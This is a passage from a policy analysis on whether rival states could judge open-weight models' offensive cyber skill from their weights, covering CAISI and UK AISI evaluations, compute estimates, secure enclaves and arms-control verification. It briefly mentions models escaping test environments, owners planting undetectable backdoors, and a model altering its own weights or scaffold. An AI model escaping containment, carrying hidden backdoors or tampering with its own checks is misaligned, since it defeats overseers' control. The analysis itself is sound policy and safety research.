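Here θ<sub>i</sub> is the model's capability and δ<sub>j</sub> the task's difficulty, and CAISI picks the values that best fit the table of successes and failures. It reports θ on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. In the May evaluation, which covered five subjects including cyber, GPT-5.5 had 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro had 800. The difference of 460 points multiplies the odds by 10<sup>1.15</sup>, or about 14, so on a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time. CAISI calculates θ entirely from test outcomes, not from the model's weights.

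UK AISI ran two of the same models on its own tests, with much larger token budgets, for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and ten attempts at The Last Ones, the 32-step attack range, with 100 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on the short tasks and Opus 4.5 on the range, which were released four and almost seven months earlier, respectively. Raising the limit on the short tasks to 50 million tokens changed the scores but not which American models were comparable.

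GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 on the range up to step 11 and then stalled. UK AISI could not tell from the record of its attempts whether the model lacked the cyber skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. An explanation of what went wrong inside the model would have helped, but the institute did not have one.

The institutes did not need Kimi K3's weights to get useful measurements of the model. Their joint assessment appeared on 23 July 2026, before Moonshot released the weights, which it had promised by the 27th. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, and it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The unusual way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests the institutes could run, so their estimate is less certain than for other models.

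### Why the scores are probably too low

CAISI switched off the safeguards that American companies build around their models, but left the refusals trained into each model. OpenAI removed refusals from gpt-oss and fine-tuned it to be a better attacker, but CAISI did neither to the Chinese models. The refusals made little difference to exploit work, since GLM-5.2 never refused on the ten ExploitBench tasks that CAISI checked. UK AISI made no special effort to improve the open models' scores either, and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly.

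Attackers can choose a better scaffold than the evaluators' plain one. A report on Chinese AI by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party describes breaches at several of South Korea's largest banks in September and October. According to the public reports it cites, the attacker used an open-source penetration-testing tool built in China and powered by a DeepSeek model.

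A test can also overestimate skill if the model has seen the tasks or the developer has picked flattering ones. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI corrected for this with a different set of tests, which it had fixed in advance and which included some that nobody outside could have trained on. It put the lag at about eight months.

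### What the files show without a run

An analyst can work out a model's parameter count in minutes by adding up the array sizes in the file's header. GLM-5.3, Z.ai's model of August 2026, has 753 billion parameters. The parameter count and the number format determine how much memory the weights need. At one byte per parameter, GLM-5.3 takes up 753 gigabytes. Nvidia's H200, one of the chips CAISI used, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone need at least six H200s. A standard server has eight, which leaves room for the activations the model keeps while it processes a long text. Kimi K3, at roughly 1.6 terabytes, needs at least 12 chips and therefore two servers.

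The architecture then shows how much compute each token takes, which depends on how many parameters are active. TechBriefly's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.1 model surpassing competitors in benchmarks* (2026) reports about 40 billion active parameters per token for GLM-5, an earlier model with 744 billion in total, against 104 billion for Kimi K3. A defence ministry that also knows how many chips a rival has can work out roughly how many copies of the model the rival could run at once. The number of copies matters in an attack on many targets, but it doesn't determine whether any one copy can break into anything.

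The tokenizer and configuration files reveal some of the developer's intentions. A vocabulary with many Chinese words suggests a model meant for Chinese text, and a conversation template with a place for tool calls suggests one meant to work as an agent. The settings for GLM-5.3 offer three levels of reasoning effort. A model can have all of these features and still be bad at hacking.

Comparing two weight files can also show whether the models are related. Further training usually changes the weights only a little, so a close match between two large files is strong evidence that one model was built from the other, or both from the same base. The House Homeland Security Committee is worried that someone can adapt a public model, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing its origin. Comparing weights would be a good way to catch this, but the agency would still have to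 test how the changes had affected the model's skill.

### From size to training compute

Size also allows a rough estimate of how much computing went into training. During a forward pass, each active parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so the pass costs about two operations per active parameter. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to adjust every parameter and costs about twice as much again. The total is therefore about

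training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of tokens of training text. The architecture gives N, but D is not in the file. Analysts have to guess it, and reasonable guesses cover a wide range.

| Tokens of training text (assumed) | 40 billion active parameters, as in GLM-5 | 104 billion, as in Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 trillion | 2.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations | 6.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
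| 40 trillion | 9.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> |

The two columns overlap. If Z.ai trained on 40 trillion tokens and Moonshot on only 10 trillion, Z.ai's smaller model would have used more training compute than Moonshot's larger one.

Compute is still worth estimating, because more of it generally produces better models. An analyst who knew nothing else would be right to expect less from a model with 1 billion parameters than from one with 1 trillion. Among large models, though, size is a poor guide. The larger version of OpenAI's gpt-oss has about 120 billion parameters, while Kimi K2 Thinking has about a trillion. In CAISI's December 2025 results, gpt-oss scored higher on Cybench, by 49.5 to 40.0, but Kimi K2 Thinking scored higher on CVE-Bench, by 50.5 to 42.2.

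### Two models on one base

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is the clearest evidence against judging skill by size. According to its model card, *GLM-5.3*, it uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and every gain came from post-training, the training done after a model has learned to predict text. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* describes this as more reinforcement learning in synthetic practice environments. The card's cyber results are below, with Kimi K3 for comparison.

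| | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | about 750 billion | about 750 billion | 2.8 trillion |
| CyberGym, finding flaws (%) | 77.2 | 84.5 | 80.0 |
| ExploitBench (%) | 24.4 | 54.4 | 32.2 |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved in 2 hours (of 869) | 29 | 105 | 36 |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved in 6 hours (of 869) | 39 | 130 | 70 |

The formula for training compute gives the same result for GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 because N and D are the same. It leaves out reinforcement learning, which changes the values of the weights but not their number. Yet GLM-5.3 solved more than three times as many ExploitGym tasks as GLM-5.2, with a modest improvement at finding flaws and a large one at exploiting them. Kimi K3 solved about a third as many tasks as GLM-5.3 after two hours and more than half as many after six.

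Ranking the Chinese models by size in July 2026 would have put Kimi K3 above GLM-5.2, consistent with the joint assessment. By mid-August that ranking no longer matched the models' cyber capability, because Z.ai had kept training a model a quarter of Kimi K3's size.

Other evaluators confirmed the jump. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues tested the model at Anthropic and found that it could build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview could (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). They also report that CAISI judged it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as capable as its predecessor at writing exploit code, according to a Japanese news report (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026). On the research group Epoch AI's cyber index, GLM-5.3 matches the level the best closed models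 had reached six to seven months earlier (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

Z.ai also seems to have been surprised, writing that cyber capability developed faster than it had expected as it scaled up post-training. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company held back the weights for two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safety controls. Z.ai had the weights at every stage, as well as the training data and the full history of the run, far more than a rival with a copy of the weights would have. Nothing suggests that it tried to forecast cyber skill by studying the weights, but its other information did not give it an accurate forecast.

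Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, causes errors in the other direction as well. A company that distils can get some of the benefit of another company's computing, so its model may be better than its size suggests. The House Homeland Security Committee attributes much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models in this way. The benefit may be uneven across skills. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain why Kimi K3 did so much worse at cyber tasks than the American models. One possible reason is that American models with their safeguards on often decline exploit work, so their outputs would contain few examples of it to learn from. In that case, two models with similar general scores could differ greatly in offensive skill, and neither file size nor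 a general benchmark would show the difference.

### The same tokenizer, very different skill

Something similar may have happened at OpenAI, though outsiders can't check the weights. Goworek and colleagues found matching token counts for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, which suggests that the three models share a tokenizer and perhaps a base model. Yet their abilities differ widely. Networks that Astra wrote to play Breakout averaged 457 points, while one that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote scored 14. Of those two models, only Astra finished the harder British cyber range.

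This evidence is only suggestive. Equal token counts on twelve short texts don't prove that the models split the texts at the same places, and the models' weights may differ completely even if their tokenizers match. Still, the equal counts show that the small files released with the weights would have been little help in predicting which of these models could finish the cyber range. The two GLM files are better evidence because anyone can download both.

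### Why evaluators run the models

The agencies' choice to run the models is weak evidence that cyber skill cannot be read from the weights, because none of these evaluations describes a failed attempt to do so. The agencies ran the models because it was easy. By UK AISI's estimate, a 100-million-token attempt at The Last Ones costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so ten attempts with either model cost less than $500. At the price Kundu paid, having a language model read a trillion weights once would cost millions of dollars. An agency that can cheaply observe the skill directly has little reason to develop an uncertain method.

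Running models also lets an agency compare scores for models from different countries. CAISI tested the American models through their makers' online services, without the weights. It could not have compared GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.5 by reading weights unless OpenAI had shared the weights for GPT-5.5.

An intelligence agency could be working on weight inspection without saying so, since the House report has a classified annex and the committees received classified briefings. UK AISI publicly lists its Model Transparency team's research among the safety work that needs direct access to weights, but it reports no cyber score from that research.

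The House Homeland Security Committee warns that the behaviour and security properties of Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect, which is a reason to want more than test scores. That concern is mostly about hidden behaviour, and the case for examining a model's weights is stronger for detecting hidden behaviour than for measuring skill at exploiting software.

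Public weights also let researchers test any claim that a model's skill can be read from its weights. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 are one pair with known scores. Another is DeepSeek's R1 and its update R1-0528, which scored 16.7 and 35.5 on Cybench. A researcher could remove the names from the files and ask a person or program to judge from the weights which model in each pair is more skilled at hacking, and by how much. Guessing would pick the right model in a pair half the time, so a convincing result would need many pairs, including some where the newer model is not the better one.

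## Whether better interpretability would make inspection useful to a rival

Government evaluators run rival models because doing so takes few resources. If interpretability improved greatly and someone built a tool that could estimate offensive cyber skill from a weights file, the tool's value to a rival state would depend on what access the rival had. A rival with a stolen or public file would gain the least, because it could run the model instead.

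### A rival that has the file

A tool that reads capabilities from weights would let a state that can already run the model evaluate it a little faster. It might also find abilities that the tests miss, because evaluators only test for what they think of. If the tool listed a skill that nobody had tested, they could write a task to check for it.

Safety is another reason to inspect a model's weights before running it. Goworek and colleagues attribute the interest in auditing models without running them partly to incidents in which models escaped their test environments, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. This reason is weaker for a government than for a company, because a government can reduce the risk by using machines with no outside connection.

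A rival given a model's weights to inspect would also gain the model's capabilities, because a complete copy works as well as the original. *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, a 2026 policy memo by Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, lists weight theft among the ways foreign or criminal actors could gain American cyber capabilities. An owner that wants to keep its advantage would therefore not offer a rival the weights to inspect.

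### A rival that may look but not run

Reading the weights would matter more to a rival that could see them but not run them. This is unlikely to happen by accident, because an inspector who can read the weights can also copy them, and most states that would care about the answer could find the dozen or so chips that Kimi K3 needs. To prevent the rival from running the model, the owner would have to keep the file on its own premises, let the inspector's program examine it there, and release only a verdict.

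Such a site is technically possible, at least for smaller models. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on secret questions from MLCommons, an industry group. Google did not see the questions, and the evaluators did not see the weights. The test used a secure enclave, a part of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into the chip, which uses them to sign a fingerprint of the software it is running. Each side checks the fingerprint before sending anything in.

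Each side may also want to hide some of its code from the other. The enclave allows this if the hidden code calls only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. Once both sides have approved the code, the enclave runs it and releases the agreed result.

The enclave in this test ran the model on questions. An interpretability tool could replace the questions, but it would have to outperform them, since the same site allows both. A model's owner might still prefer interpretability if it feared that tests would produce working exploits for an inspector to study, although a site that releases only a verdict largely removes that danger.

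Rival states would find it harder than these partners did to trust the site. The protection fails if the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer work together against a user. In this test, Google owned both the model and the cloud, and its services also signed and verified the enclave's report. Outsiders could not inspect some of the proprietary code. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which ran the evaluation, accepted these conditions, but a Chinese inspector of an American model would have good reason to refuse them.

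The test also used a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and Kimi K3's weights alone would fill the memory of 20 such chips. Trask and colleagues name clusters of protected chips as the next step. They speculate that enclaves could make cyber evaluations safer, because if a model altered its own weights or scaffold, they would no longer match the fingerprint and the run would stop.

### What a reading tool would have to do

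To be useful to a rival, a tool would have to meet six requirements. The table compares each with the closest result so far.

| Requirement | Closest result | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Work on trillions of weights | Programs that analyse models of a few hundred million weights | A calculation that measures skill at any size |
| Name a specific skill | Readers have named a game and picked out a sycophantic model | A test on cyber skill |
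| Put a number on the skill | Predictors of accuracy for small image classifiers | Many related models with known cyber scores |
| Show that a skill is absent | A complete translation of one small network that an AI model had written | The same for a trained network |
| Withstand an owner who prepared the file | Backdoor detectors that work on the kinds of backdoor they know | Reliability against unfamiliar tricks |
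| Prove that the file is the model in use | Signed fingerprints from secure hardware | Hardware that both rivals trust |

A rival needs to know how often the model completes a long attack, for example whether it succeeds in three attempts out of ten or in nine. Calling it "good at exploiting software" would not distinguish it from any other leading model of late 2026.

A rival that steals the weights can run the model, so it hardly needs an interpretability tool. The fifth requirement therefore matters mainly when the owner presents the weights for inspection, because the owner has had time to prepare them and may have inserted an undetectable backdoor. The rival would depend most on the tool in that case, but would also have the most reason to distrust its results.

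### Optimists and sceptics

Takehi and colleagues proposed "auditing without evaluation", in which AI agents would find "hidden problems or capabilities" without running a model. Their best evidence comes from a trained network that had to drive a car over a ramp, which requires backing up first. The network failed all 256 attempts. GPT-6 Astra, using no tools, changed 3.5 per cent of the network's weights in a single edit, and the edited network succeeded in all 1,024 test runs. Maier, who criticises much of their work, accepts this result as solidly measured. Astra could not have done this reliably without understanding something about what the trained weights did, but this was one edit on one task.

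In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hoped for a "brain scan" that would probably reveal a wide range of a model's problems, as well as its "cognitive strengths and weaknesses". He said he would bet strongly on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years, and set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. He also thought that looking inside models might make it possible to characterise their dangerous knowledge, which is close to what a rival state would want.

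Even if Amodei is right about the timing, the methods he describes involve running the model, so a rival able to use them could also test it.

Goedecke thinks a smart human researcher could do everything that Takehi and colleagues reported, so the experiments did not reveal a new ability to see inside networks. Goworek and colleagues found a related limit when they asked Astra to write a network from scratch for recognising handwritten digits. Its networks averaged 49.6 per cent accuracy, against 96.7 per cent for a trained one. Comparing each image with the average picture of each digit reached 82 per cent. Astra did well on Breakout because a few rules are enough to play it, whereas nobody can write down a few rules for recognising a 9. Exploiting software is probably more like recognising digits than playing Breakout. The digit test measured how well Astra writes networks, though, and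 reading them may be easier.

Fujimoto and Benz (2026) work at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an American government laboratory that also works on nuclear verification. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, they judge that interpretability can't yet produce conclusive evidence that experts everywhere would accept. A reading of the weights that convinced only the people who made it would not settle a dispute between two governments.

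Goworek and colleagues reasonably point out that AI agents don't need superhuman insight to be useful, because much interpretability work consists of repetitive inspection and there are millions of features to go through. Agents also improved from guessing to full marks on the game test in under a year, so doubts based on what the models of November 2026 can't do may soon be out of date. But more labour helps only when researchers know what to look for, and they don't yet know that for cyber skill.

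### Why presence would come before absence

An interpretability tool would probably be able to show that a model has a skill long before it could show that a model lacks one. It only needs to find one mechanism to show that the skill is there, and a single successful run can then confirm it. Ruling the skill out requires accounting for every part of the model that might contribute to it, including the parts the tool can't interpret.

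Amodei's figures illustrate how far apart the two tasks are. Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but he thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, in which case the search found about 3 per cent. Suppose a skill leaves 20 recognisable features in a model, and a search finds each of them independently with a 3 per cent chance. The chance of missing all 20 is

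0.97<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.54

so the search would miss the skill more than half the time. An agency that thought the skill as likely as not beforehand, and then found nothing, should still put the probability at

0.54 ÷ (0.54 + 1) ≈ 35 per cent

If offensive cyber skill depended on 20 features, a search that found half of all the model's features would miss all 20 only about once in a million tries. But this estimate is valid only if the features are independent and the person inspecting the weights would recognise them. If the skill rests mostly on general abilities such as planning and persistence, few of its features may be recognisably related to security.

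Any finding of absence would also hold only for the file as it was that day, since further training can add a skill.

A state that wants to deter a rival can show that its model has an offensive cyber skill by running the model. Parties to an agreement limiting such skills would have to establish that a model stays below some level. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) notes that, for sufficiently advanced systems, it may be impossible to prove that testers have drawn out a model's full ability. Reading the weights could therefore contribute most to this kind of agreement, but the absence of a skill is the hardest thing to show that way.

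### Whether the file is the model in use

An inspector also has to know that the owner uses the file being examined, because even a perfect reading of the wrong file is worthless. Interpretability can't help with this.

Scher and Thiergart describe a way to check that the model in service is the one that was inspected. Secure hardware would calculate a hash of the weights during the inspection and again in service, and sign both so that the inspector could compare them without seeing the weights. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes completely if any number in the file changes. They estimated in November 2024 that this would take one to four years to develop, and they doubted that existing chips could withstand attack by a well-resourced state. Hashes are also too strict for models that change often, because even a tiny update produces a new hash. A tamper-proof record of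 changes could show that one model came from another with few alterations, but a few alterations may be enough to change what the model can do.

Another method uses a zero-knowledge proof, which lets someone verify that a claim is true without learning anything else. In *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025), the model's owner sends each answer with a proof that the model computed it correctly, without revealing the weights.

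None of these methods rules out a second, better model that the owner has not mentioned. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, therefore treat undeclared computing as a separate problem from checking the models that a state declares. They propose six layers of verification, and none of them involves estimating skill from weights:

- security features in the chips themselves
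- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure, for example, a data centre's power use
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- ordinary intelligence work.

Baker and colleagues see the central task as identifying which models, data and code a state used so that inspectors can test them. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), inspectors walking through an AI data centre would find no physical traces that distinguish permitted computations from forbidden ones.

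The six layers cover projects that use thousands of chips for months, such as training a frontier model. A state that had already trained or stolen a model could run it on a few dozen chips, far below that scale.

### The comparison with warheads

Nuclear inspectors have long faced a similar problem, since they must confirm what a weapon is without learning how to build it. Fujimoto and Benz give an example from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25. The two missiles looked identical from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads emitted.

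GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 resemble the two missiles in that they match in size and base model but differ greatly in skill at exploits. A hash would show that the files differ, but inspectors would have to run both models to find out which is more dangerous.

Warhead inspectors have two main approaches. The attribute approach measures characteristics such as the mass of plutonium, while the template approach compares an object with one already known to be genuine (*Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence*, 2017). In *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (2026), Kowitt, Moore and colleagues call the genuine object a "golden copy" and explain that inspectors might get one by picking a deployed weapon at random.

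In the terms of warhead verification, reading a model's skill from its weights would be an attribute approach, and nobody knows which attributes to measure. Comparing hashes is a template approach, which works better for files than for warheads because the match is exact and reveals nothing about the contents. But somebody would first have to test the reference copy of the model, since its abilities aren't already known the way a deployed warhead's function is. Applying the warhead methods to AI would therefore probably mean testing one copy thoroughly and then checking that the others match it.

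*ZKPs* (2020) describes one way to inspect a warhead without revealing its design. The weapon's owner supplies sealed photographic films that already carry the reverse image of the test object. Radiation passing through the object adds the ordinary image, and if the object is genuine, the two cancel and the film comes out a flat grey. Inspectors learn that the objects match but nothing about their shape. A single test has an even chance of being wrong, but repeating it reduces that chance.

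To make their measuring equipment trustworthy, Kowitt and colleagues built it from about 500 large components, such as resistors and single transistors, because digital equipment can contain millions of tiny ones that X-rays can't resolve. Only 15 of the components handle the raw signal. The equipment reported only counts in two agreed time windows, which were enough to tell plates of highly enriched uranium from plates of depleted uranium. Nobody could build such equipment for a language model, because reading or running trillions of weights takes the kind of chip that inspectors can't check part by part.

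Baker (2023) concluded from the nuclear record, in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, that with enough preparation the foreseeable difficulties of verifying AI agreements would be no worse than those arms control has managed. By preparation he mostly meant developing secure ways to check hardware. However good the hardware became, deleting a file would still achieve nothing if the owner had kept another copy, whereas dismantling a warhead removes it from an arsenal.

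### Proving a skill without showing it

An owner might want to prove to a rival that its model can break into systems, without revealing how it does so. There is a mathematical limit on such proofs. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) prove that no zero-knowledge method can work for all claims whose truth depends on an outside source, such as a laboratory experiment or a doctor's opinion, even if the checker may take a long time.

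The proof uses a huge table of random zeros and ones. The owner claims that one row contains only zeros but keeps secret which row it is. A cheat could choose any row and act as if it were all zeros. The checker can catch the cheat only by looking up that row in the real table, which reveals the row the cheat chose. The same lookup would reveal an honest owner's secret.

Breaking into a live system is similar in one respect, because the system's operator sees the exploit. Chiesa and colleagues show that the difficulty disappears if the outside source signs its answers. For a cyber demonstration, a neutral laboratory could run the target system and sign a statement that the attack worked. The laboratory would still see the exploit, so both governments would have to trust it.

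The limit does not apply if both sides have a copy of the target program, because running it is then an ordinary computation. The owner could in principle prove that it has an input that breaks the program without revealing the input. But the claim would have to name the program, so its defenders would know where to look. Proving that the model found the exploit by itself would be even harder, because the proof would have to cover every forward pass involved, and a long attack can take tens of millions of tokens.

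### What the weights would still not show

Even a perfect reading of the weights would describe only part of a state's offensive power, which also depends on its scaffold, chips and operators. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt argue that defenders get little from access to a strong model unless they also have the expertise to build it into their systems and the money to run it. They note that Claude Mythos Preview costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models. Attackers need expertise and money too, although the two think attackers face fewer barriers.

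A model's weights would not show the software flaws it had already found. A state could run a model for a month, store the working exploits and then delete the model. An inspector who correctly read the weights of every remaining model would find no sign of those exploits. A strong model also loses some of its value as a weapon when defenders repair their software, but its weights would not show the change.

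Even if inspectors could find offensive cyber skill in a model's weights, it would not show intent. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that defenders need much the same abilities as attackers, such as finding flaws and testing whether someone could break in. Fujimoto and Benz say dual use is one reason the Biological Weapons Convention still has no formal verification system after decades of negotiation, and they expect military AI to be even harder to verify.

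### Would legible weights steady rivals?

No state has ever been able to read a rival's cyber capability from model weights, so there is no direct evidence of how doing so would affect deterrence. The argument that it would increase stability rests on the uncertainty governments face now. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* reports that most assessments in 2026 put China either level with the newest American cyber capabilities or slightly less than a year behind. A government that can't tell which is true may prepare for the worse case, and its preparations may alarm the other side. Better knowledge of each other's models could prevent some of this.

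That benefit depends on both sides being aware of the knowledge. If a state secretly steals a weights file and reads it, the owner can't count on any deterrent effect, because it doesn't know what its rival has learned. If only one side can read weights, the other may fear an attack timed for when it is weak.

Legible weights could also make conflict more likely. Fujimoto and Benz describe a proposed form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which rivals sabotage any state that makes a bid for AI dominance. Clear evidence that a rival's new model had crossed some threshold might trigger such sabotage, even if ambiguous evidence would not. Rivals would also have more reason to steal weights that revealed their owner's strength. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda for American research, warns that publicly naming AI assets as strategic could similarly advertise their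 value and vulnerability.

Any reading would also go out of date quickly. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt cite a British government assessment that the cyber capabilities of AI models double every four months. At that rate the capabilities grow eightfold in a year, so two states would have to inspect each other's models almost continuously to stay informed.

States can already signal secret strength without letting a rival inspect the weapon. *Assessing the Applicability of Natural Language Processing to Traditional Social Science Methodology* (2025) summarises research by Green and Long on how the United States did this late in the Cold War, through military demonstrations, public statements and selective leaks. According to that account, American officials leaked a presidential directive to the *New York Times* so that Soviet leaders would know that US missiles were aimed at them. The Soviet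 Union learned that it was vulnerable without learning the technical means that made it so.

A state can signal restraint in a similar way. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that the United States could write down rules for its government's use of AI, including a requirement for audits whenever someone removes a model's built-in limits, so that breaking the rules would damage its reputation. These signals are easier to fake than a reading of the weights would be, but a state can send them without giving its rival the model.
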